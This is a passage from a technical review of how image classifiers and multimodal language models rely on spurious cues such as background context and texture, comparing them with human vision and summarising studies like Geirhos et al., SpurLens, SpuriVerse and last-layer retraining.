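| 100% | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

Networks that saw unreliable textures early in training relied on texture less, but most of this benefit disappeared after a single epoch (one pass through the training pictures) with reliable textures. After 48 epochs, all the networks followed the texture every time. Degrading the early pictures didn't help if the texture still matched the label. Park and colleagues did not train networks on ImageNet, where the cues are less artificial and seldom match the label so consistently.

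### The data or the training method?

Moayeri and colleagues found similar class gaps across 89 models and concluded that what a model trains on matters far more than how it trains. But most of those models were trained on the same ImageNet photographs with a similar method. If this method favours simple cues, it would do so in all of them, and in much the same classes. The comparison is therefore better evidence that network design matters little than that the training method matters little.

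To measure the effect of the data, researchers have to change it and keep the training the same. Stojnić and colleagues did this with JPEG compression, which leaves traces that people hardly notice. They assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet class and varied how often a photograph received its class's setting instead of a random one. They trained a separate ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset.

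When compression was unrelated to the class, the network's features contained almost no information about compression. As the link became stronger, the features contained more of this information, and compression interfered more with recognising the object. With strong links, accuracy fell on the original test photographs but rose on test photographs compressed in the same way as the training set. This is direct evidence that a correlation in the data causes a network to rely on a cue.

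However, Stojnić and colleagues also reduced the reliance without collecting new photographs. They made a ResNet-50 much less sensitive to compression and camera type by randomly changing the colours, blurring pictures and converting some to grey during training. These changes are part of the training method, but they also alter the pictures the network learns from, so the two explanations overlap.

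The importance of each cause depends on whether the object always determines the label. Puli and colleagues study tasks in which it does. An ideal learner would ignore the background in these tasks, so any reliance on it must come from the training method or too few examples. In ImageNet, the object doesn't always determine the label. The standard crop can remove the object, and many photographs have several valid labels but only one official label. In such cases, even an ideal learner would use what accompanies the object, such as huskies to predict "dogsled".

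The data are therefore probably the main reason that ImageNet classifiers use accompanying objects at all, but the training method can make them rely on these cues more than the data justify. The size of this second effect on ImageNet is unknown. Puli and colleagues' image experiments covered two tasks with two classes each, and the label could be determined from the object alone in one task and from hair colour alone in the other.

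## Do people use context and object features in the same way?

People also recognise objects partly by what surrounds them. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, listed five relations that objects in ordinary scenes usually respect, using a fire hydrant as an example:

- Support: the hydrant rests on a surface and doesn't float.
- Interposition: it hides whatever is behind it.
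- Probability: it appears in a street, not in a kitchen.
- Position: it stands on the sidewalk, not on top of a mailbox.
- Size: it is smaller than a building.

In their first experiment, people were given the name of an object, saw a slide of a scene for 150 milliseconds, and judged whether the object at a marked location was the one named. They were slower and less accurate when the object broke any of these relations except interposition. Accuracy generally fell further when the object broke several at once. A hydrant in a kitchen caused no more interference than one on top of a mailbox, so people were using the arrangement of the scene as well as their knowledge of what usually occurs in it.

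In *The role of context in object recognition* (2007), Oliva and Torralba report a general consensus that people detect objects faster and more accurately in familiar settings, though there is some dispute about why. They cite Hollingworth and Henderson, who argued that a scene affects which answer people are inclined to give, not how well they see the object. Later experiments support an effect on perception itself, and Oliva and Torralba think several mechanisms probably play a part.

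### When context helps people

According to Oliva and Torralba, context's influence becomes evident when an object is small, partly hidden or camouflaged. In one blurred street scene, people report a car and a pedestrian, although the "pedestrian" is the same blob as the car, rotated 90 degrees. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) found that with low-resolution images, people who saw only the context recognised the hidden object about as accurately as people who saw only the object. People can therefore name an object they can't see, much as classifiers did in the ablation experiments.

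Bayes' rule explains why context should matter most when the view is poor. If the object's appearance doesn't depend on the scene, the odds that it is a hydrant and not a kettle are

P(hydrant | view, scene) / P(kettle | view, scene) = [P(view | hydrant) / P(view | kettle)] × [P(hydrant | scene) / P(kettle | scene)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that kettles are 1,000 times as common as hydrants in kitchens. If a blurred shape in a kitchen fits a hydrant ten times as well as a kettle, the odds are still 100 to 1 that it is a kettle. If a sharp view fits a hydrant a million times as well, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that it is a hydrant. An ideal observer would therefore seldom let the scene override a clearly visible object.

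Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, tested how close people come to this. They ran ten experiments with 80 people each, using photographs of 55 kinds of object. A box first marked where the object would appear. The picture then appeared, for 200 milliseconds in most experiments, and people typed a word for the object. An answer was correct if it matched one that other people had given with unlimited viewing time.

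*When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared these results with those of several networks. The table gives accuracy in percent and sizes in degrees of visual angle. A fist at arm's length is slightly more than 8 degrees wide.

| Viewer and object size | Original scene | Object alone | Pasted into matching scene | Pasted into mismatched scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, about 1° | 56.0 | 10.1 | 18.8 | 5.9 |
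| People, about 2° | 66.8 | 38.9 | 48.6 | 22.3 |
| People, about 4° | 78.9 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 38.8 |
| People, about 8° | 88.7 | 77.4 | 70.7 | 59.0 |
| CRTNet, about 8° | 92.9 | 83.0 | 87.7 | 66.4 |
| CATNet, about 8° | 81.8 | 74.8 | 78.9 | 47.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, about 8° | 71.5 | 64.6 | 64.3 | 55.0 |

The original scene raised people's accuracy by 46 percentage points for the smallest objects and 11 for the largest. Zhang and colleagues' own paper gives somewhat different figures for objects shown alone (14% for the smallest and 67% for the largest), but the pattern is the same.

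Viewing time mattered less than size. Accuracy hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues shortened the display from 200 to 50 milliseconds. Showing the scene for just 25 milliseconds before the object was enough to help people recognize it. Showing a scrambled pattern immediately after a picture is thought to interrupt further visual processing. This reduced the benefit of context when the picture was shown for 50–100 milliseconds, but not when it was shown for 200.

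### Can the wrong scene override a visible object?

For the largest objects, a mismatched scene lowered people's accuracy from 77.4% to 59.0%. Pasting accounts for part of this drop, since accuracy also fell, to 70.7%, when objects were pasted into matching scenes. The remaining 11.7 points suggest that the wrong scene can interfere with recognizing even a large, unobstructed object, although people still named most of them correctly. These tests don't show what happens when people can look at a mismatched scene for as long as they like.

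The same difference between matching and mismatched scenes was 21 points for CRTNet and 31 for CATNet, two networks designed to combine a close-up of the object with the wider scene. It was only 9 points for Faster R-CNN, an object detector. So context misled the two networks built to use it more than it misled people, but this was not true of Faster R-CNN. The comparison is rough because the networks were limited to a fixed list of names, while people could type anything. The researchers also trained the networks on COCO, so they are not ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

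Bersch and colleagues found that moving objects from their original photographs onto plain backgrounds lowered ImageNet classifiers' accuracy by 12–16 points. This is close to the 11 points people lost on the largest objects, but the pictures and object sizes differed.

People and CATNet also differed in how much they used the layout of a scene. Zhang and colleagues cut the surroundings into pieces and rearranged them. People's accuracy fell with 16 pieces but not with four, whereas CATNet's fell only with 64. People did no worse when the surroundings were moderately blurred, but a meaningless texture with similar low-level statistics did not help them. People therefore seem to need the rough arrangement of the scene but not its details. This agrees with *Spatial context in recognition* (Bar and Ullman, 1996), which found that people recognised objects faster and with fewer errors when the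 objects were in their proper positions relative to each other.

Bomatter and colleagues rendered objects in simulated apartments instead of pasting them in. They lifted objects into the air, put them in unlikely places or enlarged them two to four times, and tested how well 400 people recognised them. All these changes lowered accuracy compared with the normal scene, even enlargement, although larger objects are usually easier to recognise. Small objects that floated in unlikely places were much harder to recognise than the same kinds of object on a plain background.

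CRTNet's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.89 across the 12 combinations of scene and object size, but so did the accuracy of a version that used only the close-up of the object. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the full network uses context as people do.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

People and networks may also differ in which features of the object they use. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared people with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. A network that relies on the texture of an elephant's skin is using a core feature, not a spurious one, because the skin is part of the elephant.

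A program redrew one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images from 16 broad categories. One showed a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50 had assigned a 71% probability to "tabby cat" for the original cat photograph, but for the combined picture it assigned 64% to "Indian elephant". People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. The instructions didn't mention shape or texture.

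Let nₛ be the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ the number that match the texture. Then

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

Geirhos and colleagues found a shape bias of 95.9% in people, compared with 22.1% in ResNet-50, 17.2% in VGG-16, 31.2% in GoogLeNet and 42.9% in AlexNet. They concluded that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks are strongly biased towards texture.

They also showed that this depends on the training images. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for one trained on the original ImageNet, but a network trained on both sets and then fine-tuned on ImageNet reached 76.7%.

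#### Problems with the pictures and the score

The shape-bias score ignores answers that match neither cue. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model can therefore score highly by getting the shape right in a few pictures and giving nonsense answers for the rest. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let convolutional networks choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, the networks named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither.

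People also found many of the textures hard to identify. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape or texture and used Fleiss' kappa to measure how much they agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. People's strong preference for shape may therefore be partly due to unclear textures.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with separate, clearer pictures of shapes and textures. They scored a network by the average of 1/r, where r is the rank it gives the correct class. Texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score on this test, compared with a texture preference of 0.77 on the original pictures. But they chose shapes and textures that both people and networks recognise well, which probably pushes the result towards an even balance.

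### Removing one kind of feature at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that tests with conflicting cues measure which cue a model prefers, not how much it relies on each. They also note that the style-transfer program spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, and that the icons in the human experiment showed outlines, which may have encouraged people to answer by shape.

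An example with invented numbers shows how preference and reliance can differ. In an ordinary photograph, a cat's shape adds 6 to the "cat" logit and its fur adds 4, while the next-highest logit is 5. The network still classifies the photograph as a cat without the fur, but not without the shape. In the combined picture, elephant skin covers the background as well and adds 8 to the "elephant" logit. This is more than the 6 from the cat's shape, so the network classifies the picture as an elephant.

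Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of feature at a time in 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey.

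Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose from written category names, with a button for "not clear". The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Viewer | Original | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture reduced | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
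| ResNet-50, newer training | 93.1 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.0 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 92.9 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 93.6 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The paper's main table describes the figures for altered pictures as shares of the original accuracy, but its appendix lists the same figures for people and ResNet-50 as plain accuracies. The difference is small for them because they were all at least 92% accurate on the original pictures.

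Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 24% with the 6-by-6 shuffle. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. However, the ResNet-50 lost more than a third of its accuracy when texture was reduced, so it still relies substantially on texture.

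No filter isolates a feature completely, and shuffling creates artificial edges. Some newer training methods alter pictures in similar ways, which could make networks trained with them look less reliant on local shape. People viewed the images briefly and chose from only 16 categories, which may not represent ordinary human vision.

The pieces in the 6-by-6 grid are about 37 pixels wide. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network able to combine evidence only from patches 33 pixels wide reached 86.4% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, so pieces of this size contain a lot of information about the class. ResNet-50 may have collapsed because it needs contours that cross several pieces, or because the artificial edges between pieces interfere with its predictions.

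#### Matching the damage

The two kinds of suppression also differed in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the texture filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*.

They described each picture by a fixed set of wave patterns, without using a neural network, and calculated how well the 16 categories separated. Let J be the scatter between categories divided by the scatter within them. The damage caused by an alteration is

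SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

They then compared blurring, which reduces texture, with warping, which distorts shape, at similar levels of damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which reverses Burgert and colleagues' ranking.

This doesn't settle the dispute, because blurring also removes fine edges, and warping, unlike shuffling, keeps neighbouring parts together. Jiang and colleagues also fitted their measure, with up to 512 dimensions, to the same 800 photographs they used to calculate J(original), so overfitting may have exaggerated some of the damage. They say their conclusions depend on the alterations, models and pictures they chose, and they didn't test how well people recognise the altered pictures.

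### Differences that survive both kinds of test

A ResNet-50 with basic training depends on surface texture more than people do. It follows texture far more often when texture and shape conflict, and it lost 16 points when Burgert and colleagues reduced texture, while people lost nothing. That experiment used no icons and added no texture to the background, so neither can explain the remaining gap. But the smoothing filter might affect networks more than people just because networks have had less experience with smoothed pictures.

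The two kinds of test give different answers about whether texture outweighs shape in ordinary photographs, and the answer also depends on how features are suppressed. Later work has started to distinguish preference between cues from reliance on them. For example, *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes its cue-conflict result as a shift in preference towards shape, not as a strict reduction in reliance on texture.

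Both tests show that training can change how much a network differs from people, even when its design stays the same. Training on repainted photographs raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, and a newer training method raised its accuracy on pictures with shuffled local shape from 28% to 62%.

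## Do models trained on more data make the same mistakes?

Neuhaus and colleagues tested whether training on more photographs reduces a network's reliance on accompanying objects. They compared three versions of the vision transformer ViT-B on Spurious ImageNet, whose photographs show a cue, such as a bird feeder, without the object it usually accompanies. The version trained only on ImageNet-1k had a mean AUC of 0.850. The version trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes, scored 0.931, and the version trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k scored 0.917.

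The object-free photograph therefore got the higher probability in 15% of pairs with ImageNet-1k alone, about 7% with the larger collection, and 8% after the further training on ImageNet-1k. The extra data roughly halved this kind of error.

### Why extra class names can help

ImageNet-21k has classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, three of the cues that mislead networks trained on ImageNet-1k. In ImageNet-1k, these feeders appear only in the hummingbird class, so training never penalises a network for treating a feeder as evidence of a hummingbird. ImageNet-21k labels some photographs "bird feeder", and predicting "hummingbird" for them raises the loss.

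An extra class can also lower the probability of "hummingbird" without changing its logit. In an invented example, a network shown a photo of an empty feeder gives "hummingbird" a logit of 8 and the other 999 classes a logit of 0, so the probability of "hummingbird" is 75%. If the network also has a "bird feeder" class with a logit of 11, and 21,000 other classes at 0, the "hummingbird" logit is still 8 but its probability falls below 4%.

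This competition can't explain most of ViT-B's improvement. The third version classifies images into the original 1,000 classes, which don't include a competing "bird feeder" class, and it still kept about four fifths of the gain. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.803, 0.943 and 0.910 with the same three kinds of training, so it kept about three quarters of its gain. The larger collection must therefore have changed the features or their weights.

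Giving the spurious cue its own class doesn't always stop a model from relying on it. The "flagpole" class remained strongly affected after training on ImageNet-21k, even though that dataset has a "flag" class. Photographs of flags usually show a pole too, so the extra label does little to separate the two.

### Larger collections from the web

The web-trained models in Neuhaus and colleagues' main comparison scored between 0.88 and 0.92. Scores in their full list range from 0.80 to 0.92. The table compares networks of the same design, all of which choose among the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

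| Network | ImageNet-1k only | ImageNet-21k first | With web pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.802 | 0.892 | 0.859 (LAION-2B) |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.858–0.879 (LAION-2B) |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 0.829 | – | 0.924 (JFT-300M) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.851 | – | 0.804 (YFCC-100M), 0.850 (Instagram) |

LAION-2B has about two billion captioned pictures, far more than ImageNet-21k, but training on it improved the two ConvNeXt networks less than ImageNet-21k did. Training on a billion Instagram pictures did not improve ResNet-50 at all. The number of pictures therefore predicts improvement poorly. Labels that name the cue separately may matter more, but the training methods also differed, so this can't be confirmed from these scores.

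Neuhaus and colleagues selected the photographs based on the errors of ImageNet classifiers, including ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNet-B5. A network trained on other data is less likely to share those particular errors, so the test may exaggerate the gains from extra data.

### CLIP and the names of classes

*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) examines which of CLIP's internal features lead to wrong answers. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites CLIP's representation of a picture as a sum of a few components from a dictionary of 30,000. Many of these components respond to something a person can name.

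The researchers then estimated how much each component contributes to the match y between a picture and a class name:

Rⱼ = y − y(component j set to zero) ≈ aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ

Here aⱼ is the strength of component j in the picture. They calculated the mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ of this contribution over training photographs of the class. For a picture from outside the class that nevertheless matched its name well, they flagged any component with

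(Rⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ > 3

For example, a component that represents construction machinery contributes almost nothing to the match between "crane" and photographs of the bird. If it contributes a lot to the match between "crane" and a photograph of a building site, it exceeds the threshold, and a person checks what it responds to.

This search found more than 220 failures of four kinds. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", and others from compound names, such as "Egyptian cat". A third group involved writing in the picture, and the fourth involved accompanying objects or scenes. Only the fourth group involves spurious features in the sense used for ImageNet classifiers.

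Dreyer and colleagues compared CLIP with linear classifiers, which use the same image features but learn their class weights from ImageNet labels. They measured how well each separated photographs of the class from the misleading pictures. CLIP was more robust to accompanying cues but much worse with ambiguous names and written text. Larger CLIP models did better, and more detailed class descriptions helped, especially against written text.

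Because both methods start from the same features, the comparison suggests that training on ImageNet labels adds some reliance on accompanying cues. But the choice of pictures complicates the comparison. Fifty of the spurious cues came from Neuhaus and colleagues' search for failures of ImageNet classifiers, which favours CLIP. The others came from a search for CLIP's failures, which favours the linear classifiers.

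A classifier trained on a small labeled dataset can misuse good features. For example, Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma in skin photographs, using features from a version of CLIP made for skin images. The classifier learned to treat redness as evidence against melanoma. When the researchers added red colouring to the pictures, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

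### How SpurLens looks for cues

Multimodal language models train on still broader data. Hosseini and colleagues designed SpurLens to find the cues that affect their answers, without people having to label features. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4 lists 32 objects or background elements that often appear with the target object.
2. Further questions to GPT-4 remove parts of the object and cues that are hard to detect, such as sunlight.
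3. An object detector scores every photograph for each remaining cue.
4. The multimodal model examines the 50 photographs with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest, and answers three versions of the question "Is there a dog sled in the image?"

SpurLens uses two measures. Perception accuracy (PA) is the share of "yes" answers when the object is present, and the hallucination rate (HR) is the share of "yes" answers when it is absent. For each measure, the gap is the difference between photographs with and without the cue:

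PA gap = P(yes | object, cue) − P(yes | object, no cue)

HR gap = P(yes | no object, cue) − P(yes | no object, no cue)

A large PA gap means the model misses more objects when the cue is absent, so it partly depends on the cue. A large HR gap means the cue is sometimes enough by itself.

#### Dog sleds and seat belts

The table shows the cue with the largest PA gap for each model on photographs from Hard ImageNet. Gaps are in percentage points. The first four models date from 2024, and Qwen3.5 from February 2026.

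| Model | Dog sled: cue | Gap | Seat belt: cue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | goggles | 2.0 | rearview mirror | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2 | snow | 22.0 | rearview mirror | 6.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | snow | 16.7 | headrest | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | goggles | 14.7 | driver | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | jacket | 13.3 | headrest | 4.7 |
| A GPT-5-series model | snow | 13.3 | headrest | 2.0 |

Each group has 50 photographs and three questions, so a single photograph can create a gap of 2.0 points. To measure how much SpurLens inflates the results by choosing the largest gap, Hosseini and colleagues ranked the photographs at random 16 times and kept the largest gap. These random gaps averaged 5.3 to 9.1 points across the 15 classes for the four older models, compared with 5.9 to 15.0 for the real cues. Most of the seat-belt gaps are therefore no larger than chance would produce. The dog-sled gaps for Llama-3.2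 and LLaVA-1.6 are more than twice the average for random rankings.

These results provide little evidence about huskies. SpurLens discards any cue that shares a word with the class name, which rules out "dog" for "dog sled". But when Hosseini and colleagues deleted the sled from the pictures, the strongest cue for all three models they tested was a collar. The models wrongly reported a sled 33 to 45 percentage points more often in pictures with a strong sign of a collar than in pictures with little or none. The collar may just indicate that a dog is clearly visible.

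Deleting the seat belt also gave larger gaps. A cup holder raised Qwen2-VL's rate of falsely reporting a belt by 12.7 points, and a headrest raised the rates of Llama-3.2 and LLaVA-1.6 by 27.3 and 38.0 points. A car interior can lead these models to report a belt that has been removed, although they can usually recognise a visible belt without any particular part of the interior. The deleted region still has the belt's outline, which may contribute to these errors.

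On ordinary photographs from other classes, the HR gaps for "seat belt" were 15.3 points for Qwen2-VL, 8.7 for LLaVA-1.6, 3.3 for Qwen3.5 and zero for GPT-4o-mini. For "dog sled", ski tracks produced a gap of 13.3 points for Qwen2-VL, but no cue produced a gap of more than about three points for the other models.

#### When a false report may be correct

Across 100 ImageNet classes, the five models tested were scored as wrongly detecting the object in 5–19% of photographs with the strongest cue and in 0.2–1.9% of those without it. Some of these detections are probably correct, because the photographs came from other classes and ImageNet's single labels don't guarantee that the object is absent. For "graduation cap", the strongest cue for every model was a diploma, and the models detected a cap 30 to 36 percentage points more often in photographs with a diploma than in those without. Some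 of those photographs may really contain caps, since "academic gown" is another of the 100 classes and people in academic gowns often wear graduation caps.

Spurious ImageNet is a better test because two people checked that the object was absent from each photograph. GPT-4o-mini wrongly reported the object in 3.2% of these photographs, Qwen2-VL in 9.5%, Llama-3.2 in 11.0% and LLaVA-1.6 in 12.5%. On randomly chosen photographs, their rates were between 0.3% and 2.2%. This result doesn't depend on selecting the largest gap for each model.

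The multimodal models evidently avoid most of the errors that ImageNet classifiers make on these photographs, although the tasks aren't equivalent, because a classifier has to choose one of its classes and a multimodal model can answer "no". The cues still increase false reports several times over, so these 2024 models relied on them less than the classifiers did, but still used them.

#### Two older tests

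Hosseini and colleagues also tried two tasks on which trained networks are known to take shortcuts. In one, identifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, Qwen2-VL recognised 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women as blond. Networks trained in the ordinary way on these photographs, which include few blond men, did much worse on that group, but Qwen2-VL did not have to learn the task from this dataset.

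Qwen2-VL did less well on Waterbirds, a set of images in which birds are pasted onto land or water backgrounds. When asked whether the picture showed a waterbird, it correctly answered "no" for 96.0% of landbirds on land but only 64.0% of those on water. Llama-3.2's accuracy on landbirds fell from 70.9% on land to 39.0% on water. LLaVA-1.6 recognised 59.3% of waterbirds on water but only 13.2% of those on land. The birds are pasted onto both backgrounds, so rough edges alone don't explain these differences.

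A likely reason for the contrast is that blond men were unusually scarce in one dataset, whereas waterbirds appear near water in almost any large collection of photographs. More data can correct associations peculiar to one dataset but may reinforce those found in most photographs.

#### Does the problem lie in the image features?

In most multimodal models, a separate image encoder converts a picture into features, which the language model then processes. To test the encoder alone, Hosseini and colleagues trained a simple yes-or-no classifier on Qwen2-VL's image features for each Hard ImageNet class. These classifiers had gaps similar in size to the whole model's, so the researchers conclude that the encoder itself is biased.

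The experiment doesn't isolate the encoder, because the classifiers were trained on Hard ImageNet photographs. They could have learned the association between sleds and snow from those photographs, as Dreyer and colleagues' linear classifiers did from ImageNet. The classes with large gaps were also only partly the same for the classifiers and the full model, with a rank correlation of 0.48 over 15 classes.

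### SpuriVerse: starting from a model's errors

SpurLens can find only cues that GPT-4 suggests. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started instead from a model's mistakes. GPT-4o incorrectly answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures. It attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious correlation, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.

The researchers tested each suspected cue by generating ten pictures with it and ten without it, keeping the correct answer the same. For example, a person holding an umbrella in sunshine might lead a model to answer that it is raining, so they generated sunny pictures with and without umbrellas. They kept a case if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max. This left 124 correlations, each with one original picture and ten generated ones.

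The check is fairly weak. Suppose a model is right half the time with or without the cue. With ten pictures in each group, it has a 13% chance of showing a 30-point drop by luck. Three independent models have about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them shows such a drop. Human review had already removed most doubtful cases, but some of the 124 cues may have no real effect.

Only about a third of the mistakes involve objects that often occur together. For example, ski poles can lead a model to report skiing when someone is walking. In a slightly larger group, something conspicuous in the picture distracts from the object in question. In others, the model confuses things that look alike, such as a mannequin and a person.

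#### Accuracy in 2025

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Random guessing would give 40.7% accuracy. On the original pictures, every model scored below that, between 15.3% and 37.9%. On the generated pictures with the cue, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 51.5%. The models correctly answered 64–85% of ordinary questions from the same sources.

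Models can score below chance because a question that GPT-4o failed usually has a tempting wrong answer, which models with similar training are likely to choose too. The scores show that these models shared many of GPT-4o's errors, but not that they failed on most pictures with a misleading cue. The models tested were current in early 2025 and have since been superseded.

#### Does training on some cues help with others?

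Yang and colleagues examined whether a model can learn to resist cues in general by training on some of the 124 correlations and testing on others. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on original pictures raised its accuracy on the original pictures of unseen correlations from 35.2% to 45.6%. Training it on the more numerous generated pictures instead raised accuracy to 78.4%. Llama-3.2-11B improved from 41.6% to 59.2% after training on the original pictures.

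The test portion has only about 25 correlations, so the smaller improvement for Qwen is two or three more correct answers. The larger improvement is about 11 more, which is hard to attribute to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to attend more to the whole scene.

Qwen could also have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, because that answer was wrong in nearly every training example. Its accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right, fell by about 14 points. This drop fits that explanation, but it would also fit the researchers' view that models depend on shortcuts for some of their correct answers.

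#### Warning a model about the cues

Changing the question had mixed effects. When Yang and colleagues told models to identify possible spurious features before answering, GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose from 37.9% to 51.6%. Accuracy on ordinary questions changed by no more than two percentage points.

Hosseini and colleagues had less success. A prompt that warned about misleading backgrounds increased false reports on Spurious ImageNet for all three models they tried. LLaVA-1.6's rate rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. Asking LLaVA-1.6 to describe the picture before answering reduced its false reports to 5.6%, but also lowered the share of real objects it recognised without the usual cue, from 85.2% to 72.0%.

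### Open models in late 2026

A study from October 2026 covers newer models. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, tested 40 open multimodal language models. For each kind of object, they identified the five others most associated with it in COCO photographs. They then erased the object, filled the gap with a plausible background, and left its usual companions in place. A model's reliance on context is

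R = P(error | question about the erased object) − P(error | question about an unrelated absent object)

Both questions are about the same edited picture. Subtracting the second error rate removes the effect of a general tendency to answer "yes" and of any damage the editing does to the whole picture.

Among 18 of the models, those that relied more on spurious cues also more often said that absent objects were present when asked 558 questions about unedited photographs (rank correlation 0.78). The correlation was almost the same after adjusting for each model's tendency to answer "yes". The weakness found with edited pictures therefore also affects answers about unedited ones.

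How often the models made these errors depended heavily on the source of the photographs. Mohammad and Younis built test sets in which 80% of the questions were misleading. A misleading question asked about an absent object when at least two of the objects that usually appear with it were present. The table gives error rates in percent for 21 of the models.

| Photographs | Average model | Best model |
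|---|---|---|
| COCO | 7.8 | 4.1 |
| OpenImages | 28.7 | 17.6 |
| Objects365 | 26.4 | 17.7 |

The rates on COCO may be low because many open models have trained on its photographs. Missing labels may also raise the rates on the other two collections. For a related benchmark, the researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to check questions on which at least 27 of 30 models disagreed with the label, and dropped the 835 that it flagged. Some apparent errors in the table may likewise be correct reports of unlabeled objects.

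Mohammad and Younis did not test the strongest closed models of late 2026, and they ran half of their 30 main candidates in a compressed form that can reduce accuracy. For open models, though, the correlation with errors on unedited photographs is good evidence that they still rely on context, even on datasets such as COCO, where this now causes few mistakes.

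## Can the associations be removed?

More data weakens these associations but seldom removes them, so researchers have also tried to repair networks after training. These repairs also provide evidence about what a network has learned. A class's logit is a weighted sum of features, so a network that ignores the sled may lack a feature that responds to sleds, or the weight on that feature may be too small. If changing only the last layer's weights restores correct answers, the network must already have had the features it needed.

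### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using a method they call deep feature reweighting. They discard a trained network's last layer, keep the earlier layers fixed, and fit a new last layer on a small set of images in which the spurious cue no longer predicts the class.

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 74.9% of images in its worst group, the combination of bird and background on which it was least accurate. Replacing its last layer with one fitted on equal numbers of images from each combination raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9%. On the hair-colour task, the same method raised it from 46.9% to 88.3%.

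They also trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appeared on its usual background. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4%, but when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, it recognised at least 94% of each type of bird. A network trained and tested on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. The first network could evidently tell the birds apart, but the background overrode the bird's features in its predictions. However, these networks had first trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so they may already have learned the bird features there.

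Shah and colleagues' experiment, which used pictures that join a digit to a vehicle, avoids this problem because the networks were trained from scratch. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new last layer could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. When the digit always matched, it did much worse. A few exceptions in the training data may therefore be enough for a network to learn the object, and most cues in ImageNet have many exceptions.

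The method also works on ImageNet-trained networks, within limits. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted new last layers to a ResNet-50 to classify images into the nine broad classes of ImageNet-9. With a layer fitted on ordinary photographs, the network correctly classified 92% of objects on black backgrounds but only 86% on random backgrounds. Fitting the layer on pictures with random backgrounds instead improved both results.

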